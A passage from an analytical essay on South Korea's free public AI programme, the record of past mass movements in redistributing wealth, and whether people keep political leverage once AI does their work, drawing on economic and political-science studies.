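Solaiman points out that barriers to useful work also keep out harmful work. A large open-weight model may cost too much for either a university researcher or a criminal to run. Free computing removes that barrier for both, and a simple interface removes another. Solaiman's example is the attacker who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January 2025 after planning the attack with ChatGPT. He needed a model that was easy to use, but it didn't have to be especially powerful.

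Restrictions on the best models may also favour large companies, which can pass the security checks and sign the contracts needed for access. Suppose that vetting a customer costs $5,000. A bank would hardly notice the expense, but Maria would have to pay 250 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. She and other small users could share one vetted account through a trade association or a tenants' group. This would give them some of the bank's access without opening the model to everyone.

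A service that runs in the operators' data centres is easier to police than a model that people have downloaded, because the operator can refuse requests and close accounts. But Solaiman warns that monitoring becomes difficult with millions of queries a day, particularly in languages with few good monitoring tools. Stricter monitoring also involves examining more of what people type. This is sensitive in South Korea, where people will use the same service to ask about their taxes and, in SK Telecom's version, their medical history.

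### Dependence on the provider

The Korean government wants to make people less dependent on foreign companies, which can raise prices or withdraw a service at will, according to Koh (2026) in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, on the government's official website. President Lee Jae-myung has also cited national security as a reason, pointing to a breach involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us," he said, according to AsiaOne.

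The programme spreads control in one respect. South Koreans who now choose mostly between a few American services will have three more, and the 30% quota brings in smaller model developers such as Upstage. A company that raised its prices or lost interest would be easier to replace.

But the operators were already among the most powerful companies in the country's digital economy. When selecting them, the ministry gave 50 of 100 points to accessibility and plans for winning users, 30 to quality, stability and security, and 20 to the benefit for the Korean AI industry. 김 notes that this favoured companies that already reached many people. It was a sensible way to get AI to people quickly, but it may also make a telecoms operator or a messaging company the place where people bank, shop and deal with the state. Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform, stayed out. According to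 Nam, it reportedly saw too little return on the investment, partly because it would have had to use other companies' models.

The companies will store users' data and be responsible for leaks, while the government monitors how they use the data. KT also plans an assistant that keeps track of a person's interests, schedule and unfinished tasks, with the user's consent. A ministry official has suggested replacing operators that attract very few users, which would put pressure on all three companies. But users of a replaced operator could lose an assistant that has built up detailed records about them, unless they can transfer those records to the next one.

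The state would struggle to staff a service it ran itself. A separate government team meant to build public AI services advertised 26 specialist posts and expects to fill seven, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] "개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*. This was partly because most of the posts paid less than experienced AI developers earn in private companies. Parliament's budget office also thought the team's work overlapped with "AI for All". A public service could also reduce competition. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that government chatbots might take customers from private companies, and that the state should buy those companies' services instead.

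Lee has also proposed a "data dividend", which would pay people for sharing records of how they use the service. 송 reports his reasoning that the AI gets better the more people use it, so they should receive something in return. This would give the public a small income from AI as well as access to it. But Lee suggested larger benefits for people who use the service more. If payments were proportional to use, someone who used 20,000 tokens a day would receive ten times as much as someone who used 2,000, and the elderly man who rang up once a month would get almost nothing. People who were short of money would also have the most reason to give up their privacy.

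The government is also considering vouchers, partly to make the companies compete, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). Like Frazier's tokens, vouchers would let people decide which company gets the state's money, whereas the ministry now decides by handing out chips. People's choice would be limited if only SK Telecom, KT and Kakao accepted the vouchers, because the ministry has already picked those companies.

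## What past mass movements did to concentrated wealth

South Koreans are getting free AI without having to strike for it, but their government isn't offering them shares in the companies that supply it. People who want to build a mass movement expect owners to give up shares only under pressure. Past movements have won votes, shorter hours and better pay by putting pressure on the rich, but they have seldom changed who owns companies.

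### Machine-breaking in England

The closest precedent for resisting AI itself is English machine-breaking. In 1811, stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. They objected less to the machines than to employers who used them to make shoddy goods with cheap labour. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. A few Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a while, but the finishers' trade almost disappeared within a generation.

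The Swing riots of 1830–31 had more effect on the use of machines. Landless farm labourers burned haystacks, extorted money and food, and destroyed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. They often sent threatening letters first, signed in the name of the mythical Captain Swing. Troops put down the riots, and the authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet many farmers raised wages, at least briefly, and were slow to bring the machines back. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of their time.

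A likely reason is that threshing machines saved farmers little, because labour in southern England was cheap. If a machine saved a farmer £10 a year and he could lose a £200 barn to arson, he was better off without it once the yearly risk of fire passed 5%. Yorkshire mill owners had more to gain from their machines and could afford guards. An insurer that saves $54 on each $60 claim by using AI is much more like the mill owners.

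### The Swing riots and the vote

The riots may also have helped bring about the 1832 Reform Act, which redistributed parliamentary seats and gave more property holders the vote. In the commitment model, rulers extend the vote when people who could revolt no longer trust their promises. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tested whether fear of revolt influenced the Act.

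The timing of the riots made this possible. They peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The 1831 election, held after the reform bill had survived a Commons vote by 302 to 301, was effectively a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed.

Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. After adjusting for earlier election results, local patronage, occupations and other differences, they found that each additional riot went with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. They also checked that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before nearly all of them.

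The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots. Their figures seem to support only about a third. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points per riot, that accounts for about 4.5 of the 13.7 points.

Riots may have been more common in places already turning towards reform. To account for this, they also predicted each constituency's exposure to the riots from its travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots had spread along the roads from there. The estimated effects were two to five times as large, enough to explain the reformers' whole gain.

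Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the larger estimates are a statistical artefact, because they ignore differences in how constituencies responded and assume that each additional riot had the same effect. Saiegh rejects the claims that the riots got the bill passed and that fear of revolution made voters support it. The smaller estimate doesn't depend on the travel-time method, but it is weaker evidence that riots caused the change.

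A movement can frighten rulers into sharing power with people outside it. Even if the riots did help to pass the Act, the rioters gained little from it. The Act increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but farm labourers still couldn't vote.

The same pattern of reform under threat appears across Europe. Because rulers' fear cannot be observed directly, Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a proxy, since these might both encourage rebels and alarm governments. In European data from 1820 to 1938, one additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform, which would raise a 4% chance in a given year to about 7%.

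Countries that were about to reform anyway may have been more exposed to unrest abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. That makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Their model also helps to explain why governments sometimes send troops instead of extending the vote. An elite will spend more on repression when it expects to lose more from sharing power. Suppose majority rule would cost the elite 4 a year, and the elite values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The total loss is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 today, so the elite will choose repression unless it costs more than 40.

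### The Bolshevik revolution and the eight-hour day

Fear of revolution brought workers more direct gains after 1917. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen, 2022) argues that the Bolshevik revolution made elites in other countries grant social policies they had long resisted.

To identify the countries under the greatest threat, they looked at which labour groups Moscow invited to the 1919 founding meeting of the Comintern, its international organisation of revolutionary parties. Moscow invited only groups it considered truly radical. Across 87 countries, after adjusting for income and population, the legal working week for factory workers that year was about 11 hours shorter in countries with an invited group.

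Part of that gap existed before the revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen show that the invited countries already had a working week about three hours shorter in 1916. The gap grew to 12 hours in 1919 but had shrunk to between three and five hours by 1989, not much larger than before the revolution, although the set of countries changed as new states formed.

Another weakness is how the study measures working hours. Rasmussen and Knutsen recorded a 72-hour week for any country without a legal limit, so a new 48-hour limit could appear to shorten the week by 24 hours even if factories had already shortened it. But they found a similar pattern when they looked only at whether a country passed a law reducing hours in 1919, which invited countries were about 40 percentage points more likely to do.

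Norway provides better evidence of motive. It stayed neutral in the First World War, so mass conscription, which may have produced reforms elsewhere, can't explain Norway's. Its parliament voted down an eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915, then passed one unanimously in 1919, after the Labour Party had joined the Comintern. According to Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, the head of the main employers' federation admitted that his members would have to abandon some of their old principles. The Conservative politician Fredrik Stang said the country had to choose between electoral reform and a revolution. Parliament adopted proportional representation, which gave socialists a fairer share of seats.

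The government had also agreed to plan for bringing Norwegian firms into social ownership, but politicians shelved the idea when the danger passed, around 1923, and the owners kept their companies. As the commitment model predicts, only the laws that parliament had already enacted survived, including the eight-hour day.

### Unions and American inequality

Unions can keep pressure on employers for longer than a riot or a revolutionary scare can. In the United States, inequality fell as union membership grew in the middle of the twentieth century and rose as membership declined. But the main official survey had no question about union membership until 1973, which made it hard to tell whether unions had caused these changes.

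*Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) uses more than 500 opinion surveys, mostly by Gallup, with about 980,000 responses from 1936 to 1986. It finds that union households earned 10–20% more than similar non-union households throughout the period. When union membership was at its peak, members were less educated than other people and more likely to be non-white, so the extra pay went largely to people who would otherwise have earned little.

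They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if one household has everything. It fell by 0.053 between 1936 and 1968. Three methods give different estimates of how much of the fall was due to unions:

| Method | Share of the fall due to unions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace union households' incomes with those of similar non-union households | 24% | Ignores effects on non-union pay |
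| Compare union membership and inequality nationally over time | 35% | Other national changes may explain both |
| Compare changes between states | 14–17% | Local politics may explain both |

To better test whether unions reduce inequality, Farber and colleagues studied the 1935 Wagner Act and the Second World War labour board that promoted unions in defence plants, two federal policies that made it much easier for workers to organise. States more exposed to these policies gained more union members and became more equal. Defence production during the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions in the same way, had no such effect. This suggests that unions, rather than wartime factory jobs alone, reduced inequality.

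Unions' effect on the labour share is less certain. Nationally, union membership ten percentage points higher was associated with a labour share about four points higher, but the comparison between states puts the difference at only about half a point. Even the larger gain would make up only part of the loss if AI cut the labour share from 60% to 40%. Farber and colleagues found no sign that unions made states poorer, which counts against the fear that employers respond to unions by leaving.

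All of this concerns income. A union that wins higher wages gives its members more money to save, but the same people still own the company's shares.

### War and taxes on the rich

Unions grew fastest during the Second World War, and wars also brought the largest tax rises on high incomes. No country taxed its highest earners at more than 10% before 1914, according to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation* reports that the average top rate in rich countries that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%.

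*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass armies created a demand for fairness. If the government could conscript poor men to fight, it could also take money from the rich. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage later collected top income tax rates for 20 democracies back to 1800. The Cato Institute's review of their book, *Taxing the Rich*, says that higher top rates accompanied mobilisation for mass war but not the spread of democracy. Michigan Radio likewise notes that extending the vote had hardly changed tax rates in the countries they studied. The wartime rise was large in the United States, where the top rate went from 7% to 77% during the First World War.

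High top tax rates can make it seem that the rich paid more than they did. The top American rate of 77% in 1918 applied only to income above $1 million, an enormous sum at the time. Governments also needed money badly, so they might have raised taxes on the rich even if no soldier had demanded it.

Tchaouchev (2025) argues in *The Costs of War* that comparisons between countries can't isolate why mass war increased taxes on the rich. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raises these taxes only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

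A peaceful movement can still use the fairness argument. Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* describes an older, nineteenth-century version, in which people defended income taxes on the rich as compensation for other taxes that fell mainly on the poor. Workers who lose their jobs to models trained partly on their own writing could make a similar claim. It would probably be weaker than a conscript's, because losing a job is a smaller sacrifice than risking one's life, and the government didn't order the job losses.

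### Whether only violence reduces inequality

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only four things have greatly reduced inequality: wars of mass mobilisation, transformative revolutions, the collapse of states and deadly epidemics. Peaceful reform, he argues, has never achieved anything comparable. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. The Black Death killed so many workers that the survivors could demand far higher wages.

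Even some of the evidence for peaceful movements involves violence. Norway's reforms followed a revolution in Russia, and the share of American households with a union member roughly doubled during the Second World War. Scheidel could say that these movements took advantage of shocks they hadn't caused.

But his historical record contains few cases that could prove him wrong. For most of history, governments had neither mass electorates nor the means to tax everyone's income. Democracies with both have existed for only about a century, and world wars disrupted much of that time. The lack of peaceful democratic redistribution in the previous two thousand years is therefore unsurprising.

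More recently, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues compared taxes, schooling and inequality before and after countries became democratic or stopped being so. They explain in a VoxEU column that they classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010, combining several existing measures to reduce errors.

*Can Democracy Help With Inequality?*, a column reprinted by Naked Capitalism in 2014, reports that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national output by about 16% in the long run, so a country collecting 20% of output in tax would come to collect about 23%. Secondary school enrolment also rose, but the column reports no robust effect on income inequality.

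One explanation is that the new revenue pays for things the middle class uses. Another is that rich people keep their influence after elections begin. A third is that free schools improve poor families' lives without showing up in their measured incomes. The data on inequality are also weak, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, the result weakens the hope that majorities will redistribute wealth once they can vote.

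### The American campaign against monopoly

In the late nineteenth century, American farmers and reformers tried to use their votes against concentrated economic power. Farmers depended on lenders, on large combinations of companies known as trusts, and on railways that charged whatever local conditions allowed. Their protests helped produce federal regulation of railways in 1887. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 with only one vote against it. The act banned monopolisation and agreements that restrained trade.

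The farmers' organisations then founded the People's Party, whose members were known as Populists. In its 1892 platform, the party demanded a graduated income tax and public ownership of railways, telegraphs and telephones, and its presidential candidate won 8.5% of the vote. In 1896 the party backed the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, who lost, and the party soon faded. Southern states meanwhile used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop nearly all Black men and many poor white men from voting, which took away much of the Populists' potential support.

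The courts also blocked their early victories. In 1895, the Supreme Court struck down a new income tax and ruled that the Sherman Act didn't apply to a company that controlled nearly all American sugar refining, because manufacturing wasn't commerce. Judges were more willing to use the Act against strikes. The Act may even have encouraged concentration at first, since companies that could no longer fix prices together could still merge. More than 1,800 manufacturing firms disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904.

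The Progressives, a broader and more middle-class movement, then took up several of the same causes. The movement included journalists who exposed the trusts, small-business owners, and politicians from both main parties. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, into 34 parts. By 1914 the country had a constitutional income tax, direct elections to the Senate, a stronger antitrust law and a Federal Trade Commission to help enforce it.

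The campaign made monopoly harder to maintain but did little to spread ownership. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in each of the new companies, and those shares soon rose in value, enriching Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the old company. By most estimates, American wealth was at least as concentrated in the late 1920s as it had been before the First World War. The Populists wanted to change ownership directly by nationalising the railways, but the government took them over only temporarily, during that war.

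The income tax mattered more than the break-ups. Its top rate was only 7% in 1913, but when the First World War came, Congress could raise the rate without first having to create a tax and amend the Constitution. Taxing the rich during the war would have been much harder without the earlier peaceful campaign.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions tried more directly to transfer ownership, and they started from a much stronger position than the Populists. Around four-fifths of Swedish workers belonged to a union in the 1980s, and the unions' political allies, the Social Democrats, had governed almost continuously since 1932.

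The idea came from a problem created by the unions' success. LO, the federation of blue-collar unions, bargained for equal pay for equal work across the whole economy. Suppose one firm could afford to pay 120 kronor an hour and another only 100. If both paid 105, the weaker firm would have to improve or close, while the stronger one would keep 15 kronor for every hour of work. Equal pay therefore left large profits for the owners of the strongest companies.

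In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an LO economist, proposed a way to capture some of those profits without taking cash out of the companies. Each year, larger firms would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds that the unions controlled. If a firm's profits were 10% of its value, the new shares would be worth 2% of the company each year, and the funds would own

1 − (1 ÷ 1.02)^n

of it after n years, or half after 35. If profits were 20% of its value, it would take about 18 years. The funds would hold the shares collectively, so individual workers couldn't sell them. Sanders's bill would also use newly issued shares, but it would give the public half of each company straight away.

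LO's congress adopted the plan in 1976. That autumn the Social Democrats lost power for the first time in four decades, after an election in which nuclear power and the funds were both issues. While the party was in opposition, it and the unions repeatedly revised the plan, which became more a way to provide capital for industry than a way to give workers ownership. Employers campaigned against every version. In October 1983, a year after the Social Democrats returned to office, about 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm.

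Parliament passed a much weaker law that December. Companies would pay a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and five regional funds would use the money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and new contributions would end in 1990. The funds ended up owning only a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished them and put much of the money into research foundations.

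The plan's slowness was a serious weakness. Employers could see the threat to their control immediately, while workers would wait decades for the funds to gain a majority. Sweden then held elections every three years, so a 35-year transfer would have had to survive about eleven of them. Workers benefit from an eight-hour day the week it begins and notice if they lose it, but few Swedes would have noticed a change in their own lives when the funds were abolished.

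The funds also offered ordinary workers little personal control, so critics could plausibly say that power would pass from company directors to union officials. Many of LO's members were unenthusiastic. Paying every worker a dividend from the start might have won the funds more support, though it would have left them less money to buy shares.

Bargaining by Swedish unions had already helped make the country's incomes among the most equal in the world. Employers had largely accepted this while they kept control of their companies, but they fought much harder when the unions tried to take that control.

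### What the successful movements shared

The movements that won lasting gains usually had some way to damage their opponents' interests, some powerful allies and a party that could turn their demands into law.

| Movement | Costly disruption | Allies among elites | Party that could legislate | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Machine-breaking | Very few | None | Almost nothing |
| Swing rioters | Arson and machine-breaking | Few | None of their own | Slower spread of threshing machines |
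| Populists and Progressives | Little | Journalists, small businesses, reformist politicians | Both main parties, eventually | Income tax and antitrust law |
| Norwegian workers | Strikes and a threat of revolution | Politicians who feared something worse | Liberals and Conservatives, under pressure | Eight-hour day and fairer elections |
| US unions, 1930s and 1940s | Strikes and factory occupations | New Deal politicians | Democrats | Bargaining rights and more equal pay |
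| Swedish unions' fund campaign | Little | Almost none in business | Social Democrats | Almost nothing |

Disruption alone achieved little. The Luddites cost factory owners a lot of money, but they had no vote and no party, so the government could use the army against them. American car workers who occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37 were also breaking the law, but the state's governor refused to have troops clear the factories. The company recognised their union after 44 days, and the Wagner Act gave the union a legal framework that outlasted the occupation.

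The Social Democrats had the votes in parliament to create the Swedish funds, but without business allies they couldn't stop the next government from abolishing them. In Norway, conservatives had voted for the eight-hour day, which made it harder for them to campaign for repeal. A movement that wants a lasting share of AI profits therefore has some reason to accept a smaller share if its opponents will vote for it.

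The Populists and Progressives are the strongest counterexample to the view that disruption is essential, because they relied mainly on elections, lawsuits and publicity. But a lasting income tax came only twenty-one years after the Populists put it in their platform, and other parties enacted it after the Populists had collapsed. Norwegian workers had also demanded an eight-hour day for decades before 1919. In both cases, people had developed a specific demand long before they had the power to win it.

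### Famous successes and forgotten failures

These comparisons rest on a few well-known cases, so it is easy to mistake common features for causes. Suppose 100 movements tried to redistribute wealth and 10 succeeded, eight of them with allies among elites. Anyone who studied only the successes would conclude that such allies are nearly essential. But if 60 of the 90 failures also had elite allies, then movements with allies succeeded about twice as often as those without (12% compared with 6%), and most of them still failed.

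Historians also know much less about movements that collapsed early, because those movements left few records. This probably makes success look more common than it was. Statistical studies partly avoid the problem. Rasmussen and Knutsen, for example, included countries without a serious revolutionary threat, but they still chose a period famous for reform.

Campaigners often cite research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that hardly any campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

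The campaigns behind both figures sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or create a separate state, so neither figure measures the chance of winning a share in AI companies. Such aims have a fairly clear end, and a campaign can succeed when soldiers refuse orders and the ruler flees, but a company's shareholders remain its owners even if the government falls.

The movement against apartheid in South Africa won the vote for everyone in 1994 but did not end the concentration of wealth. The new constitution protected existing property, and the country still has one of the most unequal distributions of wealth in the world.

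How successful a movement looks also depends on when people judge it. The Populists looked like failures in 1896 but much less so in 1913, when the United States adopted an income tax. The Swedish funds looked like a modest success in 1984 but were gone by 1992.

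## Whether people keep political leverage when AI does their work

General Motors recognised its workers' union in 1937 because it couldn't make cars without the workers. Most movements that won lasting gains had similar leverage, because employers needed their members' labour and governments needed their taxes and, in wartime, their military service. If AI takes over the work, a future movement may make the same demands with much less power to enforce them.

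### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine's essay series, takes its name from this problem. Its argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because it pays, through taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting.
2. Once AI does people's work better and more cheaply, the investment stops paying.
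3. People who earn little, and whose work nobody needs, also find it harder to threaten anyone.
4. Governments and companies will therefore spend less on them, and their political voice will weaken.

Technology companies used to give programmers free gourmet meals and do their laundry, because programmers were scarce and could leave for a rival. Governments fund schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Some critics argue that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree, but they think this demand won't help if parents have no money and the government has no reason to fund schools.

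Drago and Laine think incentives usually prevail in the long run, though incentives don't decide everything because cultures and institutions change slowly. In their example from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely. An army of autonomous drones might reverse that change.

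In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion from Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites shared power. Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food. A family that owns a car factory today needs workers and customers, and it pays tax on its profits and payroll. With capable enough robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that farm its land and run its household. It would then pay no wages and sell nothing, leaving the state very little to tax.

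Carvalho presents this as a worst case rather than a forecast, but it could happen without a few companies dominating AI. If powerful AI were cheap and anyone could run it, people who already had capital could still use it to replace workers. Competition between AI suppliers would therefore lower prices without restoring workers' leverage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the deliberate ways people influence institutions, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence they have because institutions need them. People could lose political leverage without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may automate its army because its rivals have. Companies that profit from automation can then spend the profits lobbying for more of it.

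*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of the most extreme version, which requires software that can assess insurance claims and robots that can repair power lines and put down riots. If progress stopped halfway, the powerful would still need many people's work.

### What happened in oil states

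The closest precedent is a government funded mainly by oil. It can pay its officials and soldiers without relying much on its citizens' work, so the theory of the intelligence curse predicts that it will neglect its citizens.

Resource-rich countries differ in how much their people benefit from the income. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

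Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in states like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that AI-rich autocracies would provide such welfare, because a ruler who can detect and defeat rebels doesn't need to buy them off, and one who has bought them off can later return to repression.

Statistical studies mostly find that oil hinders democracy. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer, and cites a combined analysis of 29 studies that found a clear negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy.

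The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argued that earlier studies compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. They instead followed countries over long periods, using data from as early as 1800. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and many of their tests suggested a "resource blessing".

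Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. But after 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that oil states became somewhat more democratic over time, but other states had democratised much faster.

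Andersen and Ross think the difference came from nationalisation. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments seized their assets or forced them to accept new contracts. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. They estimate that an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assumed the change began.

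If they are right, the danger comes from governments collecting the money, which is awkward for supporters of public ownership. A state fund that owned half of the AI industry would give the government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. At present values, the risk in the United States would be small, because the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for is about 7% of federal revenue. The risk would be much larger if AI profits grew tenfold while taxes on wages shrank.

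### Whether democracy protects people from the curse

Apart from China, most countries that lead in AI are democracies, and the evidence that oil damages existing democracies is much weaker. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. Oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic.

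It is easy to blame oil for political problems that began before its discovery. In Guyana, ExxonMobil found large offshore oil deposits in 2015, and in 2020 the president refused for five months to accept that he had lost an election. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, trace the crisis to winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country, where disputed elections and violence had been common for decades.

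Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per person when Drago and Laine wrote, and the country is still one of the most democratic in the world. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns against assuming that other countries can copy Norway. Norway had already been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, with an honest bureaucracy and active news media.

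Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of money from something other than its citizens' work and remain accountable to them. But oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and Norwegians still do nearly all the country's work and serve in its army, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people. That situation, the strongest form of the intelligence curse, has no precedent, even in Saudi Arabia.

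### Whether competition would keep people valuable

AI also differs from oil because its owners must defend their earnings against competitors. An oil field keeps producing even if the ruler neglects the schools, whereas an AI company that stops improving may lose its customers within months. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that oil production is tied to particular places, while AI companies present AI as something every country can "grow". A government that relied on AI income might therefore still need good engineers, reliable courts and freedom for researchers to criticise one another.

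This is a good reason to expect AI states to be less complacent than oil states. However, competition rewards investment in people only while people add something that AI can't. If AI does the research too, a government may compete better by building data centres than by funding universities.

The pressure to reinvest rather than redistribute could be strong. Suppose two countries start with the same amount of AI capital. If one country's capital grows by 10% a year and the other's by 7%, because the second pays out three percentage points to its citizens, the first will have twice as much after 25 years. Drago and Laine fear that this pressure will stop countries from introducing a basic income. But a country doesn't have to be the largest to survive. Denmark is tiny compared with the United States, yet it has stayed independent without cutting its pensions to keep up.

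The mobility of AI profits is a more immediate problem. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that they are likely to move between countries much more easily than oil profits. Norway can tax oil companies heavily because they can't move the oil fields. An AI company can threaten to leave, which gives its owners leverage over a government even when the government sides with the public.

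### Why rich countries still pay pensioners

Trammell and Ho observe that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including destitute and disabled people and, above all, the elderly. They see no law of nature that would prevent these payments from continuing indefinitely. The intelligence curse, by contrast, seems to predict that governments will abandon anyone who can't work.

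They also suggest how these payments could last without any threat from the people who receive them. If one rich person evades tax, the others pay for courts and inspectors who make him pay. Each goes along because the same system would punish her if she didn't. Owners of AI might go on enforcing taxes on one another this way, although they might also agree to cut everyone's taxes at once.

Pensioners are an imperfect test of whether people keep political leverage without working, because they have several kinds of leverage. They vote, often at higher rates than young people. Most of them worked and paid contributions for decades, so workers see their pensions as earned. Workers also expect to grow old, and would have to support their parents if the state didn't. Carvalho considers the welfare state unaffordable in its present form, yet thinks no American government could end Social Security,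 the public pension system. That is evidence of how much power pensioners and their relatives have.

People severely disabled since birth are a better test, because many have never worked. Governments support them too, which suggests that compassion or a sense of fairness has some influence on policy. But they also have relatives who vote, and any worker could have a disabled child. Poor people abroad have none of these advantages, and rich countries spend well under 1% of national income on aid to them.

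The first generation of workers to lose their jobs to AI would be much like pensioners, with votes, a record of work and a strong claim to have earned support. Their grandchildren would also have votes, but might never have had a job or known anyone who did. The comparison with pensioners is reassuring about the grandchildren only if voting still gives people political influence when their work no longer matters.

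### How AI could weaken the threat of revolt

In the earlier example of Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment model, the rich had to make a lasting concession because a revolt, which was certain to succeed, was worth 50 to the poor, while a promise of occasional payments was worth only 19. If AI surveillance and policing reduced the chance of success to 30%, a revolt would be worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, before counting any punishment for failure. The promise would then be enough to prevent a revolt, and no lasting reform would follow. The rich could also pay less, because about 7.9 in each dangerous year would match the value of a revolt. If failed rebels also lost 10, a revolt would be worth 8, and the rich would need to pay only about 4.2.

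Making revolts rarer has a different effect from making them fail. If people can revolt in a fraction q of later years, the promise is worth 10 + 90q. If a revolt is worth 15, the promise is not enough if q is below about 5.6%, or one year in eighteen. People who rarely get a chance to revolt have more reason to insist on something permanent when they get one. Technology that reliably defeats protesters therefore protects a government better than technology that only delays them.

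Carvalho cites some evidence from China that surveillance works, in research by Martin Beraja and colleagues. They found that local governments buy facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases help to suppress it. AI can also watch many more people than human agents could. If a protest depends on 100 organisers all staying undetected and the police have a 1% chance of identifying each one, the whole group escapes notice 37% of the time. If the chance is 5%, the group escapes less than 1% of the time.

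Governments have also needed people to carry out repression. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government can't safely mistreat the communities they come from. Automated forces would remove this check, since they would have no family or community ties to the people a ruler used them against.

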